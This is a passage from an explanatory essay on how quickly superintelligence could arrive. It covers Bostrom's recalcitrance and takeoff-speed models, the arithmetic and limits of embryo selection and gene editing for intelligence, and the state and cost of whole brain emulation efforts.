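# How hard AI is to improve by AI-driven research, and how fast a takeoff could be, compared with other routes to superintelligence

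## What do recalcitrance and takeoff speed mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, and soon far exceed human abilities. Whether this could happen, and how fast, depends on how hard each further improvement is to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that difficulty recalcitrance. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence.

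The argument is older than these terms. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. Good's most quoted version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition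 that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* also quotes. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's conclusion needs the design step to repeat, machine after machine, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and even repetition is not enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 20 per cent better, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever one and a half times as good as the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something other than intelligence becomes the bottleneck.

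### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, turned Good's argument into a question about two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the total effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour from a skilled researcher counts for more than an hour from a novice. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain requires, so gains are slower when recalcitrance is high.

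Bostrom illustrates recalcitrance with a jigsaw puzzle. The corners and edges are easy to find, the middle is slow, and the end goes quickly again because few pieces and few gaps remain. So recalcitrance can rise and then fall within one job. The puzzle can also illustrate optimization power if we vary the number of people working on it. Two people who each need three minutes per piece place forty pieces an hour. When they reach the sky, where each piece takes twelve minutes, they place only ten an hour, and it would take eight people to get back to forty. Someone who counted only pieces per hour couldn't tell two people working on the edges from eight working on the sky. Similarly, fast AI progress may mean that improvements are easy to find, or that many people and computers are working on hard ones.

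An AI system may help to improve AI, so Bostrom splits optimization power into three parts: the effort of the system itself, the effort of the project building it, and the effort of the rest of the world. Progress depends mostly on people until the crossover, the point at which the system's own effort exceeds the other two combined. After that, any gain in the system's ability adds directly to the effort behind the next gain.

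Ordinary technologies are far from the crossover point. Katja Grace gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for the online reading group she led on Bostrom's book in 2014. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback is very small. To reach crossover, Google would have to sell something that did most of its employees' work.

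### Slow, moderate and fast

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A few weeks falls between the classes, though he counts it as fast in a later chapter. He draws the lines according to what governments would have time to do. Over decades, they can negotiate treaties, train experts and try one policy after another. Over months, they can only adapt the institutions they already have, and over hours, only preparations made beforehand matter. The moderate class is very wide, since it includes both three months and nine years, which would leave a government in quite different positions.

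How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins. Someone could expect human-level AI to be a century away and still expect superintelligence to follow within a week. The length also depends on the chosen start and end points. Bostrom measures from when a machine matches a representative adult with access to 2014 technology to when it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present humanity. A forecaster who stops at the first system that beats the best human experts will report a shorter takeoff from the same events.

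### Three shapes of growth

What happens after crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows. The simplest way to see this is to let the system supply all the effort and to assume, as Bostrom does, that its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Write I for intelligence and R for recalcitrance. Then

dI/dt = I / R

and the proportional growth rate, which is dI/dt divided by I, is just 1/R. Everything follows from that. Start the system at I = 1 and let R = 10 at the outset, so that one unit of gain costs ten units of effort sustained for a year.

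If recalcitrance stays at 10, the system grows exponentially at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. It follows I = e^(t/10) and doubles every 6.9 years.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, with R = 10 × I, a smarter system puts more effort into improving itself, but each improvement is harder by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so dI/dt = 1/10 and the system gains a tenth of a unit of intelligence every year. This growth is linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

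If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, say R = 10 / I, then dI/dt = I²/10. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5, and the third 1.25. If the doublings continue this way, their times add up to 10 years, so in this model intelligence becomes infinite at year 10.

| Recalcitrance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (10) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | exponential |
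| Rising with intelligence (10 × I) | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | linear |
| Falling with intelligence (10 / I) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | faster than exponential |

Nobody in the field seems to expect growth to actually reach infinity. Ord treats the infinity as physicists treat singularities in their models, as a sign that something outside the model must take over before the date when the curve becomes infinite. The curve could still describe much of the growth before then. Falling recalcitrance also doesn't always produce an infinity. If it falls slowly enough, growth outpaces any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

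The table specifies the shape of growth but not its speed. If the time unit were days instead of years, even the linear case would go from 1 to 8 in seventy days, which is about as fast as a moderate takeoff gets. A takeoff can therefore be short even if growth never accelerates, and growth can accelerate for a long time before anyone notices much. Arguments about takeoff often fail to distinguish speed from acceleration.

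*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues against Bostrom that there is no intelligence explosion if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence. Recalcitrance could rise because a system that makes the easiest improvements first has to search longer for each later one. This argument is right, and Benthall does not present it as decisive. But Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom describes diminishing returns when he introduces the term "recalcitrance", and he argues that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rises moderately, provided that effort grows quickly enough.

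Bostrom gives an example that combines people's effort with the system's own. He first supposes that people apply constant effort and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware and software. Since constant effort produces ever larger absolute gains, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. He then adds the system's own effort and assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way. The first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of crossover and, in the model, becomes infinite at 18 months.

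This example depends heavily on the assumption that outside effort stayed constant. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same progress would imply constant recalcitrance, and faster growth in effort would imply rising recalcitrance. Bostrom offers the example "for illustration only", and it is most useful for showing how much a forecast can depend on the history of inputs. The assumption that twice the intelligence supplies twice the useful effort is just as doubtful, and economists' growth models break it into parts that researchers can try to measure.

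### What is it that grows?

All these calculations treat intelligence as a single quantity, but it may grow in at least three ways. Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster; collective superintelligence, which consists of many lesser minds working together; and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that is beyond people, much as some human work is beyond chimpanzees. Grace, in another of the reading-group guides, *Superintelligence 5*, compares them to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better cakes. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the other two.

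Speed is the easiest to quantify. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives the example of scientists who think a million times faster than people. They would get through about 115 years of thought in an hour, though they might still have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. It is harder to work out how much intelligence additional minds provide. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one, whereas one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. It is also hard to say what a tenfold increase in quality would be.

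Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone supplies one. IQ can't serve as that unit. Bostrom points out that if we learned some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we wouldn't know what it could do, or even whether it had the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might just be very good at IQ tests.

The lack of a unit also means that the three shapes of growth depend on the measure chosen. If a system's score grows exponentially, the logarithm of that score grows in a straight line. Measured by the logarithm, the system's recalcitrance rises steeply instead of staying constant, even though the machine and the dates are the same. Statements such as "recalcitrance is rising" therefore mean little unless we know what the speaker is measuring. Recent modellers mostly measure something narrower than intelligence, such as the computing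 power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure of research capability that holds only for a given mix of tasks, and states that it is not a universal scale of intelligence.

### Five routes to superintelligence

AI is one of five routes that Bostrom considers.

- Artificial intelligence is software that people build or train directly, without copying a particular brain.
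- Genetic enhancement, the strongest of several biological methods, raises human intelligence by selecting embryos or editing genes.
- Whole brain emulation scans a particular brain in detail and runs a simulation of it on a computer.
- Brain–computer interfaces connect a living brain to a machine, usually through implants.
- Networks and organisations link many people, with better tools and rules, so that the group can solve problems its members could not.

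There is no common scale for comparing progress on these routes, which might mean ten extra IQ points in a child, a simulated mouse brain or a better-run laboratory. Recalcitrance can also change along a single route. Engineers may need halls full of scanning machines to make the first human emulation, but they would improve it afterwards by editing software, which could be far easier. With better nutrition, progress gets harder, because the gains are large for malnourished people and almost zero for people who already eat well. So a route that looks hopeless today may become easy after human level, where the takeoff begins, and early success on another route may be a poor guide to how far it can go.

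The routes are easier to compare if we ask four narrower questions. The first is about recalcitrance in the strict sense, which is how much money, labour and computing power it takes to get a noticeable improvement from where a route stands now.

Another is generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, from one system or person to a better successor that can continue the work. It can matter more than the size of the gains. Two routes might each gain 10 per cent per round, one with rounds of 25 years, about a human generation, and the other with rounds of six months. After 25 years, the slow route would be 10 per cent above its starting level, and the fast one would be at more than a hundred times its starting level. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. Ord proves that growth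 cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

A route's ceiling is the point beyond which further effort brings no improvement. The skull limits brain size, and embryo selection can only use genetic variants that already exist. Software has limits too. Benthall observes that once a program performs a calculation perfectly, its accuracy cannot improve, so recalcitrance there becomes infinite. Other parts of the same program may still have much room for improvement.

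The last factor is how easily a gain can be copied. An improved program can run the same day on every suitable computer its owner has, and each copy can help develop the next version. By contrast, embryo selection improves the prospects of one child, who needs about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade, and the next couple has to repeat the whole process.

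## How far and how fast could genetic selection and editing raise human intelligence?

Embryo selection adds a genetic test to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for a few days. It then takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and computes a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The clinic places the embryo with the highest score in the womb first and tries the next one if that embryo doesn't survive.

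The embryos differ because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. Selection only picks the best-scoring of the children the parents could have had anyway, so the gain depends on how many embryos there are, how much they differ, and how accurately the score ranks them.

### The arithmetic of choosing one embryo

expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × accuracy of the score among siblings × spread of genetic values among siblings

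A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten such draws is 1.54 on average. An embryo's genetic value is the IQ we would expect from its genes in an ordinary environment. A score's accuracy is its correlation with that value, so a score that predicted the value perfectly would have an accuracy of 1.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among sibling embryos. One way to get that number is to start with the variance of IQ in the whole population, which is 225 (the square of its standard deviation, 15). If genes account for half of that variance, and half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, the genetic variance between siblings is 56.25, and its square root is 7.5.

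With ten embryos and a perfect score, the gain is 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom got the same figure by simulating ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper. A score that captures a tenth of the genetic variance among siblings has an accuracy of √0.1, or 0.32, and gives about 3.6 points, almost a third of the gain from a perfect score.

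| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain, perfect score | Gain, score capturing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.7 |

The gain from embryo selection grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos, so choosing from 1,000 embryos would raise intelligence only about twice as much as choosing from ten. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the ratio slightly lower, at 1.7.

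### What real scores deliver

Karavani and colleagues also tested embryo selection using DNA from real adults. They paired the adults at random, simulated embryos for each couple, and ranked the embryos with a genetic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The top-ranked embryo of ten came out about 3 IQ points above the average embryo. The top-ranked of five, the usual number from one IVF cycle, came out about 2.5 points above.

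A couple can't count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues give the example of average parents who choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, more than the study's own score does. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but the 95 per cent range would run from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The study also examined 28 large families whose children had grown up, using height because it had no IQ data for them. *Questions and answers on our paper*, by Carmi Lab, the group of one of the senior authors, reports that the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

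Many embryos never become children, which cuts the gain further. Gwern Branwen modelled this in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) with data from two groups of IVF patients. In theory, selecting from ten embryos with the best genetic score then available would gain about 3 IQ points. Once the model included the number of eggs these patients produced and the losses from freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the estimated gains fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points in the two groups.

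Published accuracies can also mislead, because researchers usually measure them by comparing unrelated people. Such comparisons pick up more than the effects of a person's own DNA. For example, parents who carry variants linked to high ability may also provide a home that helps their children learn, so some of the score's accuracy may come from differences between homes. Siblings share their parents and ancestry, so accuracy from these sources can't help anyone choose between them.

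*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* (Lin et al., 2025) used data on non-identical twins from England and Wales to compare how well polygenic scores predict traits among unrelated people and within twin pairs. At age 25, the correlation between the score and general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 within twin pairs. The correlation for height fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53.

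We can use the formula to convert the 0.15 into IQ points by replacing the spread of siblings' genetic values with the spread of their measured IQs. If half the population's variance lies within families, that spread is 10.6 points. The gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 0.15 × 10.6, or about 2.4 points, and the gain from five is less than 2. Public scores have improved a little since. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) combined two of them and raised the share of variance explained at age 25 from 9 to 12 per cent. That figure is again for the population, and the accuracy between siblings is probably lower.

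In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates how much better the scores could get, using a large study of siblings in which common variants explained 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. Even an ideal score built from those variants would gain about 6 points from ten embryos. Gusev notes that one person's result changes by 8 points on average when they retake an IQ test a month later. Branwen's ceiling of 9 points is probably too high because it came from unrelated people. Gusev's may be too low, since short, noisy tests hide part of the genetic effect and rarer variants also matter. A ceiling between 6 points and the 11.5 of the perfect score seems a reasonable guess.

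### Companies, laws and customers

The American company Nucleus Genomics advertises a larger effect. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents would gain only about 7 points, because without the test they would get an average embryo. Even that gain would require the score to correlate at about 0.44 with siblings' IQs, three times the correlation Lin and colleagues found.

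Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, charges about $50,000 for a product that includes IQ and sells a cheaper one without it, according to a comment on *The practical guide to superbabies*. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) writes that venture capitalists in the United States are funding such companies, while professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and scientists disagree. The review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) found that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care.

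Screening embryos for traits such as IQ is legal in the United States, whereas British law permits embryo screening only to prevent serious inherited disease, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported when Karavani's paper came out. In surveys, 13 to 28 per cent of the public approve of testing embryos for intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Shulman and Bostrom reply that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose quickly.

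Small average gains can still matter at the top of the IQ range, where many scientists are. If every child gained 3.6 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly double. But Branwen doubts that selection will ever reach more than about 10 per cent of American births, because it requires IVF. At that level, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about a tenth, and they would start research careers more than twenty years after the programme began. Shulman and Bostrom forecast that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts over the next 50 years".

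Selecting for intelligence may also change other traits, because one variant can affect several. Carmi Lab warns that the variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Branwen replies that these variants are mostly linked to lower disease risk, so selecting for IQ tends to improve health, and that a clinic can include the known risks when it ranks embryos. That should work for measured risks, but each extra trait in the ranking leaves less room to select for IQ. The genetic scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, mostly because researchers collected the data from Europeans. Larger and more varied samples could fix much of that.

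### Many generations in a laboratory

Selection could raise intelligence much more if it were repeated over generations. If the standard deviation among embryos stayed at 7.5 IQ points, using a perfect genetic predictor to choose the best of ten each time would add 58 points after five rounds and 115 after ten. The real gains would be smaller because selection reduces genetic variation. Ten rounds would also take about 250 years with ordinary reproduction.

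Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to do the same within a few years. Carl Shulman first described it in 2009, and MIRI's *New Paper* considers it relevant to making AI safe. The method has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to take six months or less.
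3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to a large gain, and only then let an embryo develop into a child.

Ten rounds of embryo selection would take about five years. Even with a score that captures only a tenth of the genetic variance, they could add up to 36 IQ points, more than a single round could with a thousand embryos and a perfect score. But the score would probably become less accurate over the rounds, because scores mostly rely on markers near the variants that affect intelligence, and each round of crossing reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from their variants.

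Step two is the one that researchers can't yet do. Branwen describes steady progress in growing eggs from stem cells, mainly in rats and mice and to some extent with human cells, but thinks reliable control of the whole cycle still needs fundamental breakthroughs. He estimates that the method is more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. According to EA Forum, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first child from lab-grown sperm or eggs would be born by 2033. Completing ten successive generations without a serious error would be much harder than producing one such birth.

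Repeated crossing within one family causes inbreeding, so the programme would need many donors. The final embryo might therefore be barely related to the couple who raise the child. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this could put parents off. They also point out that a programme could spread its fixed costs over many children.

### How high is the ceiling?

*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, compares embryo selection to flipping coins and hoping for heads. We can use the coins to estimate how far the genetic route could go in principle. Suppose 1,000 variants affect intelligence, all with equal effects, and the better version of each is as common as the worse one. Everyone carries two copies of each gene, so a person's genetic value is like the number of heads in 2,000 flips, which averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 22.4. If genes account for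 half the variance in IQ, one standard deviation in heads is worth 10.6 IQ points, so each head is worth about 0.47 points. A person with 2,000 heads would be about 470 points above average.

That number assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them, so it isn't a reliable prediction. Lin and colleagues tested for differences in how scores predict ability at the high and low ends and found no sign of any, so simple addition works well within the existing human range, but we have no data beyond it. A brain with every "better" variant might need more energy than the body can supply, or might not develop normally. Still, the example shows why selection takes so long to run out of helpful variants. Ordinary people carry only about half of the helpful copies, and even an unusually gifted person has perhaps 70 or 80 more than average.

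Gusev raises another problem for selection over several generations. In some family studies, genetic variants associated with higher intelligence in the people who carry them seem to be associated with lower intelligence in those people's children. In one analysis of British data, the correlation between the two effects was −0.59. If the pattern is real, part of the gain could reverse in the enhanced person's children. Gusev thinks it more likely that something not yet understood is distorting the data, but that would also be a reason not to base ten rounds of selection on the same scores.

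### Editing instead of selecting

Embryo editing changes the DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The gain doesn't depend on how many embryos a couple has, and editing can add variants that neither parent carries. In the coin example, 24 correct edits would match the 11.5 points from perfect selection among ten embryos. With 10,000 variants instead of 1,000, each edit would add only about 0.15 points, so matching that gain would take 77 edits.

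Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the difference. Selection doesn't, because an embryo that has a harmless marker next to a useful variant usually has the variant too, so embryos can be ranked by the marker. Changing only the marker would achieve nothing. Branwen adds that every edit can damage DNA elsewhere, and that the technique did not yet scale beyond a few different edits per embryo. Karavani and colleagues noted in 2019 that children had already been born from edited embryos, but making dozens of precise changes for a trait like intelligence would be a different task. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, still calls the effects of embryo editing on the human species unclear.

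Chemically synthesizing a whole genome, with the best known variant at every position, would be the most complete form of genetic enhancement. Branwen estimated that this would cost about $1 billion and was at least 15 years off. It would reach the limit of genetic enhancement in one step, wherever that limit is, but no one knows what the variants would do together.

### A "biointelligence explosion"

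The philosopher David Pearce argues that enhanced people could design still better successors, as Good imagined machines doing, and calls the result a biointelligence explosion. In the obvious form of this argument, enhanced parents have enhanced children, who improve the enhancement methods before having children of their own.

The obstacle is generation time. Iterated selection would shorten the breeding, but an enhanced person would still need two decades or more before they could improve the technology. After five years in the laboratory and 25 years of growing up and studying, the first scientist from such a programme would begin work about 30 years after it started. Ordinary scientists would have been using computers to improve the methods throughout that time, so the newcomers would join a field that had already advanced.

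With one round of ordinary selection every 25 years, a family line would get four rounds in a century. Even if each round added the full 11.5 points, the total gain would be 46 points, which would put the average child at a level that about one person in a thousand reaches today. A society of such people might do science much faster than ours, but it would still fall far short of the end point that Bostrom sets for a takeoff.

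Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, largely agrees. He expects improvement from parent to child to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and says this is no "Biosingularity". The intelligence explosion he describes depends on adults editing their own genes with help from narrow AI (software that is good at particular tasks). They would use their increased intelligence to find better edits, and repeat the process within one lifetime. In principle this avoids the twenty-year delay between generations.

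But the delay partly returns when these people want to know whether an edit worked. Pearce concedes that proper trials of genetic enhancement would take decades, and expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves instead. Self-experiments are quicker but much less informative, particularly since, as he says, everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. Someone who changes twenty genes and feels sharper a year later can't tell which changes helped, or how the others will affect them in old age. One edit can also lead to another. In Pearce's example, mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better but also feel more pain, so a person who copied the change might alter a second gene to dull the pain, and then have to deal with its side effects.

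Editing genes in adult brains may also have little effect on intelligence, because many of the variants behind differences in intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, and changing them afterwards would not rebuild it. Pearce proposes growing new brain tissue from stem cells and eventually enlarging the skull, but he has no example of either making a person more intelligent.

Pearce proposes to speed up the slow trials by testing edits in computer simulations first. Accurate simulations could help a great deal, though researchers would still have to check them against living people. Most of the fast work would also move from the enhanced brain into software, and Pearce himself points out that people can copy software without limit and easily edit, test and debug it.

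## How close is whole brain emulation, and what would follow once it worked?

A whole brain emulation would be software from the start, so its owner could copy it without waiting for a child to grow up. The hard part is making the first one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the job into three steps:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians preserve it after death, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with a microscope sharp enough to show synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.
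2. Translate the images into a model. Software and people trace every neuron from slice to slice and list its connections. They also have to work out how each cell behaves, for example how much input it needs before it fires.
3. Run the model on a computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

This plan doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. If the model has all the parts, and each part responds correctly to its neighbours, the whole should behave like the original. But this only works if details below some level, such as the movements of single molecules, don't affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the existence of such a level as an open scientific question, and warn that emulation could be infeasible without one.

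They expected researchers to start with a worm, then emulate an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. The field is still near the start of that list. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, computer models reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has a validated emulation of the whole animal.

### Maps of flies, mice and people

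The largest brains that researchers have mapped completely are those of fruit flies. FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. One laboratory took the 21 million electron microscope images used to make the map (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026). Software traced the neurons through the images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes (Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026).

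Newer maps add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced such a map of a male fly in September 2026. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026).

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest from a mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the mouse's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the sample's neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and a whole human brain is about 1.4 million times that size. People have fully checked only 104 of the human sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

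### What a whole map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each checked neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. We can roughly estimate the cost of mapping larger brains by multiplying these figures by the number of neurons, about 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a person. The table also scales FlyWire's 33 person-years by neuron count.

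| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $16,500 a neuron | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| Cost at $100 a neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Checking at FlyWire's pace | 16,500 person-years | 20 million person-years |
| Storage for the raw images | 1 billion gigabytes | 2,000–2,800 billion gigabytes |

The $100 price is probably too low for mammals, because their neurons are larger and have more connections. The mouse sample has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with about 360 in FlyWire. New AI methods can compress the images up to 128-fold, which may ease the storage problem.

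Faster microscopes and AI tracing brought the price down. The latest tracing software has cut the most important error rates at least tenfold. If checking time fell in proportion, a mouse brain would take about 1,650 person-years to check, which 330 people could finish in five years. But checking now costs about as much as taking the images, so even error-free software would only halve the combined cost. Further savings would require cheaper imaging. Expansion microscopy could provide it by swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses.

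The price of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years since 1986. If it kept falling at that rate, a map of a mouse brain would cost $1 billion in about 15 years, and a human one in about 70. This is a crude extrapolation from very few projects, and better AI could shorten both times considerably. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives a more optimistic estimate, with a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all.

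Lack of money and people could also slow work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Even Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the FlyWire images, is now using the $19 million effort to offer the technique for many smaller projects, and isn't looking for another huge brain to map.

### Why a wiring map doesn't behave like a fly

An emulation requires more than a perfect wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

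A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or the electrical properties of each cell. Mineault explains that in a 2024 model, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in FlyWire the same properties and set each connection's strength to its synapse count times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. This crude model still reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming, which is evidence that a fly's wiring determines much of what it does.

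Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body in 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's headline claim, but the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes touch and taste signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand.

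The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The legs are then moved by separate controllers that imitate the walking of real flies, which the team took, with slight changes, from an existing virtual fly body. Visual signals have little influence on the model's behaviour, and the model mostly lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. So the demonstration shows that brain activity can steer a virtual body, but much of the skill in its walking comes from the controllers.

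Other fly demonstrations raise the same question of how much the wiring contributes. One developer made a fly's wiring map play *Beat Saber*, a video game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Mineault reports that this version was trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of visual input. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* uses FlyWire as the structure of an artificial neural network that makes a simulated fly walk and turn. With enough training, a network can do well even if its wiring is wrong, so a good test is whether the real map does better than a scrambled one.

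A brain map also leaves out the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a female fly map that includes the nerve cord. The researchers found that the strongest influence on a body part's motor neurons usually comes from sensors in the same part, while brain regions seem to have a weaker, supervisory influence. They inferred this from the wiring, so it still needs experimental tests. Earlier work on flies and worms has found cases where the wiring did not match the measured activity.

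Translation is therefore the step that blocks progress, as it was in 2008, but the difficult part of it has changed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers were collecting images faster than they could process and interpret them. AI has since made tracing neurons far easier, though checking the traces is still slow for mammal brains. The unsolved problem is how to infer from the structure of each neuron and synapse what it does.

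Researchers could avoid that problem if they could record every neuron in a living brain and adjust the model until it matched. No one has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's and about 1 per cent of a mouse's, and they are usually too slow to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules that link structure to behaviour in small animals, where both can be measured, and then applying these rules to scans of larger brains.

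That might work, but flies are an unusually easy test case. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that wiring accounts for much of how they function, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. An emulated scientist would also have to keep learning, or it would be like a person who cannot form new memories.

Some projects use a quicker method that doesn't require scanning every synapse. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford scientists plan to collect brain data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it. The article also reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. By Zanichelli's definition, the result would probably be a simulation.

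### From the first emulation to a cheap one

If someone overcomes these obstacles and runs a human emulation, recalcitrance could then fall sharply, since only software and hardware would remain to be improved. But the first emulation might be too expensive to be much use.

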